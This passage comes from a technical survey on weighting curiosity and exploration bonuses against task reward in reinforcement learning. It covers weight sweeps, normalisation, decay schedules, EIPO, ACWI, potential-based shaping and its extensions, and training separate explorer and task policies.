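RetNet and GatedDeltaNet did best with a bonus weight of 0.03. GRU did slightly better at the smallest weight but never did well, probably because it couldn't retain the path that the bonus helped it find. The team then tried a weight of 0.1 on RetNet and GatedDeltaNet, and both collapsed. At 0.03, both had reached a success rate of about 0.22 by the same point in training.

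The evidence for the collapse comes from one run per network, stopped after 5 million steps. Chance is still unlikely to explain it in both cases, since 0.22 is three to four times the standard deviation between runs at a weight of 0.03. The rest of the sweep is less reliable than it looks, because each figure averages up to six combinations of other settings instead of repeated runs with the same settings. The team also used a weight of 0.03 for NovelD and in two other environments without a new sweep.

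The formula from the start of this section gives a possible reason for the collapse. In a related version of the task, the weighted E3B bonus at λ = 0.03 averaged about 0.02 per step. Over a full episode of 128 steps with γ = 0.995, that is worth about 1.9, and at λ = 0.1 it would be worth about 6.4, while the goal is worth at most 1. But agents at λ = 0.03 went on to solve the task more than half the time with the better networks, even though, by the formula, the bonus was already worth more than the goal. Their bonus wasn't constant, since E3B shrinks as the agent covers the grid, and they also collected some of it on the way to the goal, so the formula gives the right order of magnitude at best.

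### A bonus can rescue a frozen agent

Training can also fail when the weight is zero. Malegaonkar and colleagues added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path. The best policy stays on the path, so the penalty doesn't change it. Without a bonus, however, every network ended with a success rate of zero. The agents learned to avoid falling and stayed on known safe tiles until time ran out. They never reached the goal in 20 million steps, so they had no success to learn from.

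Adding either bonus, E3B or NovelD, prevented this. In the runs with reported timing, agents with a bonus first reached the goal within 10,000 steps. With the penalty in place, GatedDeltaNet succeeded 58% of the time with E3B and 59% with NovelD.

The weighted E3B bonus was 2.6 times the penalty for falling, and the NovelD bonus was 0.3 times. The paper concludes that a bonus doesn't need to outweigh the penalty to get the agent moving. That may be right, but NovelD concentrates its bonus on first visits. If 0.3 is an average over all steps, the bonus for a single step onto a new tile could still have been larger than the penalty.

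In a second variation, agents received a reward of 0.1/128 for re-entering a tile they had already visited. Collecting this reward forever is worth only 0.16, well below the value of the goal, so the best policy again stays the same. Yet without a bonus, the success rates of the five memory networks fell from 14–20% to 2–7%. The formula can mislead here because it compares two policies that the agent could follow, but an agent that finds the small reward first may never discover the better policy. With E3B, RetNet and GatedDeltaNet reached 55% and 62%.

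### Normalising the two rewards

The simplest way to make λ easier to choose is to divide the bonus by a running estimate of its standard deviation. A bonus measured in pixel errors and one measured in bits then have similar sizes, so the same λ gives both roughly the same weight.

Normalising the bonus, like the rescaling in VIME, can stop it from fading as the designer intended. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) subtracts the average bonus of each batch, divides by the standard deviation and sets negative values to zero. If the errors follow a bell curve, this bonus averages about 0.4 per step however well the model has learned. In the ten-step example with γ = 0.99, the agent would then abandon the goal at any λ above about 0.023.

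The designer can normalise the task reward too. Chen and colleagues keep a running discounted sum of the task reward and divide each reward by the spread of that sum across parallel copies of the game. This fixed the problem in *James Bond* but helped little in *Elevator Action*, where the mean score was 45,704 without a bonus, 9,778 with RND and 12,121 with RND and a normalised task reward.

Differences in such details make it hard to reuse a published weight. *RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) reimplemented eight bonuses with standardised normalisation and training. On a MiniGrid task with a key and a door, ICM and RND each solved 60% of episodes, up from 0% in earlier work, while another bonus, RIDE, fell from 25% to 12%. A weight copied from a paper is only a starting point unless the designer also copies the normalisation.

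### Lowering the weight on a schedule

A decaying weight starts high, while the agent needs to explore, and falls as training goes on. Yuan and colleagues write the usual exponential form as

λₜ = λ₀ (1 − κ)ᵗ

where λ₀ is the starting weight and κ is the decay rate. With κ at one in a million, the weight halves about every 690,000 steps. If the weighted bonus starts at 0.05 and doesn't fade by itself, it takes about 1.7 million steps to fall below the limit of 0.009.

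Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser (2022), in *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning*, compared a constant weight with two kinds of decay on MiniGrid tasks. One follows an S-shaped curve:

λₜ = A + (K − A) / (1 + exp(−16B(1 − t/F)))²⁰

K is the starting weight, A is the final weight, F is the planned length of training, and B is the smoothness of the drop. With B = 1 and A at a hundredth of K, the weight is still 99% of K halfway through training. It falls to about 70% of K after three-quarters of training and below 4% after nine-tenths.

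The other kind adjusts the weight according to how much bonus the agent has been collecting. It multiplies the base weight by the bonus return from the latest stretch of play divided by the average from earlier stretches, with this ratio capped at 1. If the agent now collects half its usual bonus, the weight halves, and the weighted bonus falls to a quarter of its usual level. Early returns are often very large and would keep the average high, so Andres and colleagues also proposed averaging over recent play only.

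A schedule for the bonus weight fails when its timing doesn't suit the task, for example when the weight drops before the agent has found the first task reward. Chen and colleagues found that linear decay improved on plain RND overall, but more exploration late in training seemed to help in some games, such as *Carnival*.

In RND and ICM, how fast the bonus shrinks depends on the weight and also on the predictor, because the bonus fades faster when the predictor learns faster. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021) treats the predictor's learning rate as a separate decay setting and tests values from one in a billion to one in a thousand.

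### Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization

Chen and colleagues designed Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO) to adjust the weight of the bonus according to whether it is reducing the task reward the agent earns. EIPO starts from the requirement that the agent should maximise the combined return, but only among policies that earn as much task reward as the best possible policy.

Nobody knows in advance how much the best possible policy earns. EIPO therefore trains two policies, a mixed policy that learns from both rewards and a task policy that learns to earn task reward. The task policy's return stands in for the unknown maximum. A multiplier α turns the constraint into part of the objective:

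combined return of the mixed policy + α × (task return of the mixed policy − task return of the task policy)

For the mixed policy, this amounts to a reward of (1 + α) × task reward + bonus at each step. The effective weight of the bonus is therefore 1/(1 + α), or 0.67 when α is 0.5 and 0.1 when α is 9. The agent updates α by

α ← α − step size × (task return of the mixed policy − task return of the task policy)

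α rises when the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task policy, which reduces the bonus's influence. It falls when the mixed policy earns more, because exploration is then helping with the task.

Running both the mixed policy and the task policy in the game at every stage would take twice as much experience, so EIPO alternates between them. While one plays, the other learns from its experience. EIPO switches when the objective stops improving, and updates α at the end of each stage in which the mixed policy learned. Switching after every update worked worse, perhaps because neither policy had time to improve. Learning from the other policy's experience is only reliable while the two behave similarly, so EIPO limits how far they can diverge in one update.

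In the grid world with the red dots, α fell for about the first 500,000 steps, levelled off as the agent found the goal, and then rose. The table compares mean scores in four Atari games. The decay and EIPO results also use the normalised task reward.

| Game | No bonus | RND | RND, normalised task reward | RND with linear decay | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
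| *James Bond* | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| *Elevator Action* | 45,704 | 9,778 | 12,121 | 19,251 | 48,303 |
| *Gopher* | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 4,929 |

In the first two games, normalisation accounts for most of EIPO's advantage over the worse of the two older options. *Elevator Action* is better evidence for the method itself. Across all 61 games, an EIPO run had a 65% chance of outscoring a run without a bonus and a 59% chance of outscoring one with linear decay. The team also tried five values of λ for RND on six games, and none worked well on all six.

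EIPO doesn't always prevent losses. In *Gopher* it lost the large gain from RND, and in *Asterix* it averaged 12,472, compared with 14,313 without a bonus. It also did less well with ICM. When the agent dies in *Kaboom!*, the screen flashes bright colours that ICM can't predict, so the agent earns a large bonus for dying. EIPO reduced the damage there, but in *Enduro*, where the two rewards conflicted more sharply, it couldn't turn the bonus off completely.

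Another method, *MaxInfoRL* (2024), also uses a constraint to set a weight automatically, in this case the weight of an information-gain bonus.

### Weighting by correlation with later task reward

EIPO applies one balance to the whole game. The method of Nguyen and Nguyen, called ACWI, learns a different weight for each state:

r = task reward + α × β(s) × bonus

Here α is a small constant (unrelated to EIPO's multiplier), and β(s) is the output of a small neural network. After each batch of play, the agent computes the discounted task reward that followed each state, then adjusts the network to increase the correlation between the weighted bonus and this later reward. States where surprise tends to come before success get a larger weight than other states. A penalty keeps β(s) close to a reference value.

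Nguyen and Nguyen compared ACWI with constant weights from 0.1 to 2 on five MiniGrid tasks, using ICM for the bonus, with five runs each. On four of the tasks, the agent learned faster or more steadily with ACWI than with most of the constant weights. They plot the learned weights for two of these four tasks, and in both the weights drifted towards their minimum as the agent mastered the task.

The fifth task was a large empty room, where the agent gets no task reward until it reaches the goal. ACWI had no clear advantage there. When the task reward is always zero, it can't correlate with anything, so β(s) stays near its reference value. The method therefore can't help a designer choose the weight for the period before the first task reward, when a bonus matters most in a sparse-reward task.

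Correlation may also pick out the wrong states. States just before the goal have high returns whether or not exploring there is useful, so the network could raise the bonus where the agent should just finish the task. The comparison with constant weights may also be flawed. ACWI multiplies its weights by α = 0.001, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the constant weights were multiplied by the same factor. If they weren't, ACWI's advantage may come largely from using a much smaller bonus.

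All these methods replace one number with several:

| Method | New settings | Values in the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising | Which statistic, over what period, and whether to rescale the task reward too | Usually a running standard deviation |
| Exponential decay | Starting weight and decay rate | Vary by task |
| S-shaped decay | Starting and final weight, smoothness, planned length of training | 0.05 and 0.0005 over 20 million frames in one example |
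| Decay by recent bonus | Base weight and averaging period | Vary by task |
| EIPO | Starting α, its step size and a limit on its changes | 0.5, 0.005 and 0.05 |
| ACWI | Constant α, range of β(s), strength of the penalty, reference value, and the network's size and learning rate | 0.001, 0.1 to 2, 0.001, 1, and two layers at 0.0005 |

Replacing λ with other settings is worthwhile if they carry over between tasks better than λ does. EIPO has the best evidence for this, since it used one set of values for all 61 games with RND. Its weaker results with ICM suggest that a different bonus may need different values.

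### A tuning procedure

1. **Run the agent with the bonus at zero.** If it learns the task, the bonus may be unnecessary, and this score is the one to beat. If it never earns a task reward, the task is sparse for this learner. If its episodes all run to the time limit while it avoids every penalty, it may have frozen, and even a small bonus could help.
2. **Measure both rewards.** Log the raw bonus and the task reward over a short run, then normalise the bonus. If the task reward varies a lot in size, test a normalised version of that too, including in a run without the bonus.
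3. **Estimate a ceiling.** Put the size of the task reward, a rough number of steps and γ into the formula for b*, and divide the result by the average bonus that an agent still collects late in training. The answer is a rough guide to the largest sensible λ.
4. **Sweep around it.** Try weights about three times apart, from a hundredth of the ceiling to a few times above it, with at least five runs each. If the best weight is at either end, extend the range. The sweep has gone high enough when performance clearly falls.
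5. **Choose by task reward alone.** The runs should be as long as the real training run, since distraction may show only after the agent has found the goal.
6. **Repeat the winner and the zero run with new random seeds.** The best of many settings usually owes something to luck.
7. **Add decay only if the records call for it.** The typical sign is an agent that finds the task reward early and then keeps chasing the bonus. It is safer to start the decay once the agent earns task reward regularly than at a fixed step. An adaptive method is worth trying when there are many tasks to tune, and it should have to beat a constant weight with the same normalisation.
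8. **Tune again after any change to γ, the episode length, the size of the task reward or the predictor's learning rate.** Each of these changes what the same λ does.

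## Checking that the final policy is still best for the task

Even with a well-chosen weight, training can end in a policy that isn't the best one for the task. The designer needs to check which policy is best under the summed reward, whether the bonus fades to zero, and which policy the agent learns in the training time available. The agent may not learn the best policy even when the reward favors it. In the MysteryPath experiments, a small penalty left the best policy unchanged, but agents without a bonus froze and never reached the goal.

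*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews rewards that designers add to a task reward. It separates two questions: whether a solution for the summed reward also solves the task, and whether the summed reward is easier to learn from. Theorists have answered the first question for certain kinds of bonus, but know much less about the second.

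### Bonuses that fade

Fading the bonus limits how much task return the final policy can lose. Suppose that late in training the weighted bonus is between 0 and b on every step. No policy can then collect more than b/(1 − γ) in discounted bonus, so the policy that maximizes task reward plus bonus falls short of the best task return by at most that amount. With γ = 0.99 and b = 0.0001, the shortfall is at most 0.01. But with a count bonus of 0.1/√N, the agent would have to visit every state a million times to get b that low.

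Strehl and Littman's algorithm does not need so many visits. It adds its count bonus, β/√N, to the estimated reward of each state-action pair and then plans with its learned model. Suppose one action reliably gives a reward of 0.5 and another has averaged 0.2. With β = 1, and looking only at the next reward, the agent keeps trying the second action until 0.2 + 1/√N drops below 0.5, at N = 12. The remaining bonus of 0.29 does no harm, because the second action's total is still lower.

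This works only if β is large enough to cover the likely error in the estimates. With β = 0.1, an agent that got no reward the first time it tried a good action might never try it again. The guarantee also requires a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards, a separate count for each state-action pair, and accurate planning. Under these conditions, the agent is very likely to behave almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps. A neural network trained on screen images meets few of these conditions.

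Information gain fades as well, and Caron and colleagues estimate how fast. They assume noise of constant size and starting beliefs that don't rule out the true dynamics. If the agent models its world with a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian method for learning smooth functions, the bonus shrinks at a rate of

n^(−1/(2 + d/k))

where n is the number of observed transitions, d is the number of dimensions in the model's input, and k measures how smooth the true dynamics are. With d = 2 and k = 2, the exponent is −1/3, so a tenfold drop in the bonus takes 1,000 times as much data. With d = 20 it is −1/12, and the same drop takes a trillion times as much. These rates typically apply to data collected at random, so an agent that chooses informative actions may do better.

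Caron and colleagues also prove that a policy's value under the summed reward converges to its value under the task reward alone. But the proof applies to true values, and a learner has only estimates of them.

### What a fading bonus leaves behind

Learned values can stay too high long after the bonus ends. In an earlier example, an agent could collect a bonus of 0.01 per step forever, worth 1 at γ = 0.99, or walk to a goal worth 0.37. Suppose the agent has learned the value of 1 and the bonus then drops to zero. The next step gives no reward, but the update target still includes the discounted old estimate, so it is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the target, the estimate falls by only 0.1% per step. It takes about 990 more steps to fall below the goal's 0.37.

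Many agents also store past experience and train on it repeatedly. If the stored rewards include an old, larger bonus, the agent keeps learning from that bonus. The designer can avoid this by storing the task reward separately and recomputing the bonus. Bahrpeyma notes that existing theory gives little direct guidance on how a changing bonus interacts with stored experience and neural networks.

A bonus can also disappear while the agent still depends on it. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted a method called Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), training 20 agents on *Montezuma's Revenge* with an RND bonus that fell steadily to zero by halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. In the second half, the agents received only the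 task reward, so the policy that maximized their reward was also the best one for the task, but they moved away from it.

### Bonuses that persist

A bonus that restarts every episode can permanently change which policy is best. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from DoorKey, a MiniGrid task with a key, a locked door and a goal worth 1. The bonus for a tile is λ/n, where n is the number of visits to that tile in the current episode.

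Suppose the agent is one move from the goal and has visited its current tile n times. Waiting one step reduces the discounted task reward by 1 − γ, because the agent reaches the goal later, and adds a bonus of λ/(n + 1). With γ = 0.995 and λ = 0.02, the loss is 0.005, while the bonus is 0.01 if n is 1 and 0.0067 if n is 2. The agent therefore gains by waiting twice in every episode. The loss from waiting is even smaller further from the goal.

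### The 1999 theorem

Designers ran into this problem with hand-made rewards before it came up with curiosity bonuses. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for making progress towards a goal, and the agent learned to ride in circles instead of going there. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell answered in 1999 with *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They showed that an added reward leaves the best policies unchanged if it has the form

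F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state the agent leaves and s′ is the state it enters. The potential Φ can be any bounded function of the state, such as a rough measure of closeness to the goal. Designers call this kind of bonus potential-based shaping. The agent gets extra reward for moving to a state with a higher potential and loses it when it leaves that state.

To prove the result, write out the discounted sum of the added rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

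F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + …

= [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

= −Φ(s₀)

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next one, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) and −Φ(s₀) are left. γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, because γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. The agent can't influence −Φ(s₀), since s₀ is where it starts. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

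The proof holds for a potential of any size. Tuning the bonus weight, by hand or with EIPO, doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward that depends only on the current move and doesn't come from a potential will change the best policy in some environment.

A two-state loop shows the difference. From state A, the agent can either leave for a task reward of 1, which ends the episode, or go to state B and come back. Suppose a plain bonus gives the agent 0.1 each time it enters B. With γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 5, so the agent never leaves.

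Now set Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 0.1. Going to B earns 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099. Coming back earns 0.99 × 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, which is −0.099 after discounting by one step. The round trip earns zero in total, and leaving is the best choice.

The γ in the formula is easy to forget. Without it, the agent earns 0.1 on the way out and, after discounting, loses only 0.099 on the way back. Looping forever is then worth about 0.05, which is harmless here, but a potential 20 times larger would make looping worth as much as leaving.

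### The end of an episode

If an episode stops after N steps, the discounted sum of the added rewards is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The first term depends on where the agent ends up, so it can change the best policy. Suppose the agent can finish in one move either at the goal, with a task reward of 1 and a potential of 0, or at a dead end, with no task reward and a potential of 2. With γ = 0.99, the first term is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 at the dead end, which is more than the task reward of 1 at the goal, so the best policy is to go to the dead end.

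The original theorem covered tasks that never end and tasks with a single final state. In 2017, Marek Grześ extended it to other tasks with episodes that end by setting the potential to zero at the last step, whatever state the agent is in. In the example, the two endings then differ only in task reward. The same rule applies when a time limit cuts the episode short.

### Why curiosity bonuses need a different proof

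In the 1999 theorem, Φ depends only on the state. A curiosity bonus depends on the agent's history, through visit counts or a network's training, so no fixed Φ(s) can describe it. For example, the same move from A to B might earn 1 the first time and 0.1 the hundredth time.

Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential may also change over time. The bonuses still cancel as long as the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same value that was added when it arrived. Suppose B has a novelty potential of 0.1 when the agent arrives, and a network update lowers it to 0.05 before the agent leaves. If the program recomputes the potential at that point, it subtracts only half of what it added, and the agent can gain reward by repeating the visit. The program should store the first value and use it for both steps.

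A designer can use novelty as a potential, but most designers want to keep a bonus they already have. A 2015 method was presented as a way to convert any reward into a potential-based one. Behboudian and colleagues later proved that it can still make later actions in an episode suboptimal, and proposed PIES instead.

### Paying the bonus back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a conversion that works for most curiosity bonuses. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), gives the agent its usual bonus until the last step of the episode and then takes all of it back:

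last bonus = −(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_(N−2)/γ)

F₀ is the bonus on the first step and N is the number of steps. Dividing by powers of γ offsets the discounting of the amount subtracted on the last step. In a three-step episode with γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 0.1 on each of the first two steps, this amount is about 0.203. Discounted over two steps, it is 0.199, which equals the discounted sum of the two bonuses.

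At any point in the episode, the bonuses still to come are canceled by the part of the charge that covers them. Only the charge for bonuses the agent has already collected remains, and no later action can change that. The proof therefore requires that a bonus not depend on actions the agent takes afterwards. RND and ICM meet this condition, but some bonuses that reward control over the future do not.

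An agent that could foresee the final deduction would have no reason to pursue the bonus. PBIM therefore helps exploration only until the agent learns that the bonus is worthless in the long run. Forbes and colleagues acknowledge that delaying the deduction makes this hard for the agent to learn.

The penalty can also teach the agent that places it reaches late in an episode are bad, when these are often the places it should explore. A second version of PBIM subtracts the average bonus at each step, so that the expected penalty is about zero. In a small task where the agent had to walk along a cliff to a goal, agents with RND or the first version of PBIM never reached the goal, while agents with the second version did as well as agents with no bonus. The second version undid the harm from the bonus, but this task didn't need a bonus.

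The longer 2024 paper extends PBIM to generalized reward matching (GRM), which can cancel each bonus after a fixed delay instead of waiting until the end of the episode. The table gives the average number of steps trained agents took to finish DoorKey, where fewer is better and the limit is 640.

| Bonus | λ = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | λ = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | λ = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | Not learned | Not learned |
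| Plain count bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| Paid back at the end | 37.1 | Not learned | Not learned |
| Paid back at the end, average subtracted | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| Paid back after 10 steps, average subtracted | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Paid back after 1 step, average subtracted | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |

The last four rows have the same guarantee, but their results range from near-optimal to complete failure. The best policy was the same in all four, but the learner found it more easily in some than in others. Each figure appears to come from a single training run with 16 copies of the task, so small differences mean little.

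### The 2025 follow-up

These conversions did badly in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent needs a bonus to make progress. With PBIM, agents never scored a point, although the team ran each version only once. Episodes in this game can be long, and the amount subtracted at the end grows exponentially with their length. With γ = 0.99, a bonus on the first step of a 1,000-step episode is subtracted at the end at about 23,000 times its size. GRM worked best with a delay of one step, but over ten runs per version it still scored significantly below plain RND.

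Forbes and colleagues designed Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), a method that changes the bonus only when the bonus would otherwise make the agent prefer the wrong action. Like RND, ADOPS uses separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus.

Suppose the agent's current policy in some state has a task value of 0.6 and a bonus value of 0.1, for a total of 0.7. Another action has a task value of 0.5 and a bonus value of 0.3, for a total of 0.8. ADOPS lowers the bonus for that action by slightly more than 0.1, which brings its total just below 0.7. If the action's bonus value had been 0.15, its total would have been 0.65, and ADOPS would not have changed the bonus. If an action is at least as good for the task as the current policy but has a lower total because its bonus is too small, ADOPS raises its bonus.

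The proof assumes accurate value estimates and a learner that doesn't settle on a policy when changing one action would clearly improve it. Early in training, the estimates are poor. Before the first task reward, there may also be no differences in task value for ADOPS to preserve. Its formula would then raise the bonus of the less novel actions to the average, which removes part of the incentive to explore.

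A variant called ADOPES phases in the correction during training. Over 20 runs, it scored significantly higher than plain RND (p = 0.038), and every version of ADOPS beat PIES. These results are the best evidence that a method with an optimality guarantee can help in a game that is hard to explore, but they come from one game and one kind of bonus.

### Shaping over the agent's knowledge

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, treat the agent's whole history as part of the state. (BAMDP stands for Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process.) A visit count is then an ordinary function of the state, and the potential can be any function φ of the history h:

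F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

A proof shows that a potential-based bonus never changes which learning algorithm is best over the agent's lifetime, and that any other bonus does so in some environment. This matters when a designer trains an agent to be a good learner. In one test, agents had ten pulls on two slot machines, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%. A plain bonus for pulling whichever machine paid out first made agents stay with it too long. The potential-based version sped up training, and the agents still reached the best strategy.

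The best learning algorithm doesn't always find the best final policy, because it may stop exploring when further exploration would lose more reward than it is expected to gain. For ordinary training, Lidayan and colleagues therefore also require that φ be bounded and never decrease. A quantity like this eventually almost stops rising. From then on, the leftover term at the end of an episode can favour one policy over another by only a tiny amount, so the policy that is best for the sum is nearly best for the task. The proof assumes episodes of equal length. If an episode ends early, the agent has to receive the rest of its shaping reward at once.

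This approach doesn't reset the potential to zero at the end of each episode. Lidayan and colleagues object to PBIM's deduction at the end of each episode because information from an episode keeps some value after the episode ends.

Their simplest example has 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. With γ = 0.9 and k levers tried, pulling an old lever gives a shaping reward of 0.9k − k = −0.1k, while pulling a new one gives 0.9(k + 1) − k = 0.9 − 0.1k, which is always 0.9 more on that step. Once the agent stops trying new levers, the shaping reward is the same for every pull, so it no longer affects the choice. Agents with this shaping reward settled on the lever that gives 10, while agents with a bonus for varied recent actions kept leaving it to pull others.

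### Returning to the noisy TV

Lidayan and colleagues also tried to make the prediction-error bonus safe around a noisy TV. Using the prediction error itself as φ doesn't work, because it rises while the agent watches and falls when it looks away. They replace the bonus with two potentials:

- **Novel states.** One potential is the error of a fixed model at the current state. Because the model doesn't change within an episode, this is ordinary potential-based shaping, and staying at the TV can't earn more and more.
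- **Better predictions.** The other potential is the best accuracy so far of the agent's learning model, measured on a fixed set of transitions. Watching static can't keep raising this accuracy.

The test world had eight states in a row, with the task reward at the far end. Near the start, a "watch TV" action moved the agent at random between two neighbouring states. The agent's model learned every other transition after seeing it once but mispredicted the TV's outcome half the time. At the smallest bonus scale that reliably trapped the agent, watching the TV gave an average bonus of about 1 per step, and the agent collected almost no task reward. Averaged over 20 runs, agents with the two potentials found the task reward sooner than agents with no bonus and kept collecting it.

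The faster learning is weaker evidence than the escape from the TV, because the potential also gives the agent a hint about the route to the reward. The fixed model's errors, which serve as the potential, were set by hand to 0 in the first state, 1 in the next three and 3 in the last four, so they rise along that route.

### The objection about learning speed

Even if a bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, the agent may not find that policy sooner, or at all. For example, a potential of zero everywhere preserves the best policy, but it adds no bonus and so has no effect on learning.

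Eric Wiewiora sharpened this objection in 2003 by showing that potential-based shaping is equivalent to choosing different starting values. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action in each state. With shaping, each update changes Q(s, a) by

step size × [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

where max Q(s′, ·) is the highest estimate in the next state. If Q̂(s, a) stands for Q(s, a) + Φ(s), the same change is

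step size × [r + γ max Q̂(s′, ·) − Q̂(s, a)]

This is the ordinary update without shaping, so an agent that starts with Q = 0 and uses shaping learns exactly like an unshaped agent that starts with Q = Φ, given the same experience. The potential is only an initial guess, and a bad guess can slow learning.

In MountainCar, the valley task from the noise tests, one guess didn't help. In this version the agent loses 1 point per step until the car gets out. Lidayan and colleagues first gave it a plain bonus for distance from the lowest point. The car went further up the slopes early in training, but the agent then learned to avoid the goal so it could keep collecting the bonus. Using the same distance as an ordinary potential removed this incentive but gave no benefit, perhaps because the agent lost reward each time the car rolled back to build up speed. A potential based on the furthest distance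 reached so far sped up learning, and the agent still learned to reach the goal.

One reply to the objection is that a good initial guess is useful. Ng and colleagues suggested using the true optimal value of each state as the potential, and this made learning faster in a grid world. Nobody knows the optimal values before training, but a rough estimate can still help. It is also hard to put chosen starting values into a neural network, so shaping can be an easier way to supply them. Finally, Wiewiora's equivalence doesn't extend to every later method. Devlin and Kudenko proved that no choice of starting values can reproduce a potential that changes over time.

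Even given these replies, policy invariance does not guarantee faster learning. The theorem only rules out the bonus changing which policy is optimal, so the designer still has to compare learning curves to see whether the bonus helps.

### Checks on a real training run

One check is to build a version of the task small enough to solve exactly. The designer freezes the bonus at its late-training values, then computes the best policy for the task reward alone and the best policy for the task reward plus the bonus. If the second policy has a lower task return, the bonus is changing which policy is best, and longer training won't fix that.

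For potential-based shaping, the designer can also add up the discounted shaping rewards over complete episodes. If the potential is zero at the end, the total should be −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. With PBIM, it should be zero. Any other result points to a bug, such as a missing γ, a forgotten final step or a potential that the program computed twice.

The full-sized agent needs a different test, since nobody can compute its best policy. The designer can train two copies of the final policy, one with the bonus and one without it. If the copy without the bonus earns more task reward, the bonus was reducing the agent's performance on the task. If it earns less, the result is harder to interpret. The PIES agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* got worse without their bonus even though they were then training on the task reward alone. A separate task policy, trained on the same experience, can help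 tell these cases apart.

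## Training separate policies for exploring and for the task

A designer can keep the bonus out of the final policy's reward by training two policies. The explorer policy plays and learns with the bonus. At every step, the agent records the state, the action, the task reward and the next state, but not the bonus. The task policy learns from these records, and the designer deploys only the task policy.

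Training separate policies removes the bias from the deployed policy. In the DoorKey example, where a persistent bonus made it worthwhile to wait twice before reaching the goal, the explorer would still wait, but the task policy would learn from the same records that moving at once is worth 1 and waiting a step is worth 0.995.

Training separate policies doesn't make the explorer better at exploring. An explorer that spends 99% of its time at a noisy TV gets only 10,000 useful steps out of a million, and if it never leaves, the task policy may have no task rewards to learn from. Bonuses can still run out too early, and exploration can still be dangerous, because the explorer is the one acting in the world.

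A separate explorer can also use information the final agent won't have. In *Individual Contributions as Intrinsic Exploration Scaffolds for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), several agents learn together. Because their explorers act only during training, they can see the state of the whole environment.

The design is more than twenty years old and still in use. Wayfarer, the 2026 Atari agent, uses a related split, and *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) trains separate explorers for language models.

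### E3: two plans from one model

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gave the idea its first strong guarantee. Their algorithm, E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit), learns a model of the environment and counts how often it has tried each action in each state. A state becomes "known" once the agent has tried every action there often enough to estimate the outcomes accurately. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least. In a known state, it works out two plans:

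- The exploiting plan earns as much task reward as possible without leaving the known states.
- The exploring plan gives the best chance of reaching an unknown state within a set number of steps.

If the exploiting plan comes close to the best possible return, the agent follows it. Otherwise it follows the exploring plan.

The proof relies on one of the two plans being good. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best possible policy averages 0.8 per step, and the best plan within the known states averages 0.5. The 0.3 difference can come only from runs that enter unknown states. No run averages more than 1, so the best policy must enter unknown states in at least 30% of runs. The exploring plan therefore has at least about a 30% chance of finding something new, and the agent can't keep finding new states forever.

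Kearns and Singh proved that the number of actions and the computing time E3 needs grow only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the planning horizon. Earlier guarantees for general tasks held only in the limit of infinite experience. But E3 has to observe the state directly and visit every relevant state many times, so it can't learn from screen images.

### Rewarding the explorer for improving the task values

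E3's explorer heads for anything unknown, whether or not it matters for the task. Şimşek and Barto (2006), in *An Intrinsic Reward Mechanism for Efficient Exploration*, instead reward the explorer when its experience raises the task policy's estimates of value:

b = p + Σₛ [Vmax(s) now − Vmax(s) one step ago]

Here Vmax(s) is the highest value the task learner has ever estimated for state s, and p is a small negative number that slightly penalizes each action. The agent keeps two sets of values, one for the task and one for choosing actions. It updates the task values from the task reward, turns any rise in them into a bonus, and uses that bonus to update the values for choosing actions.

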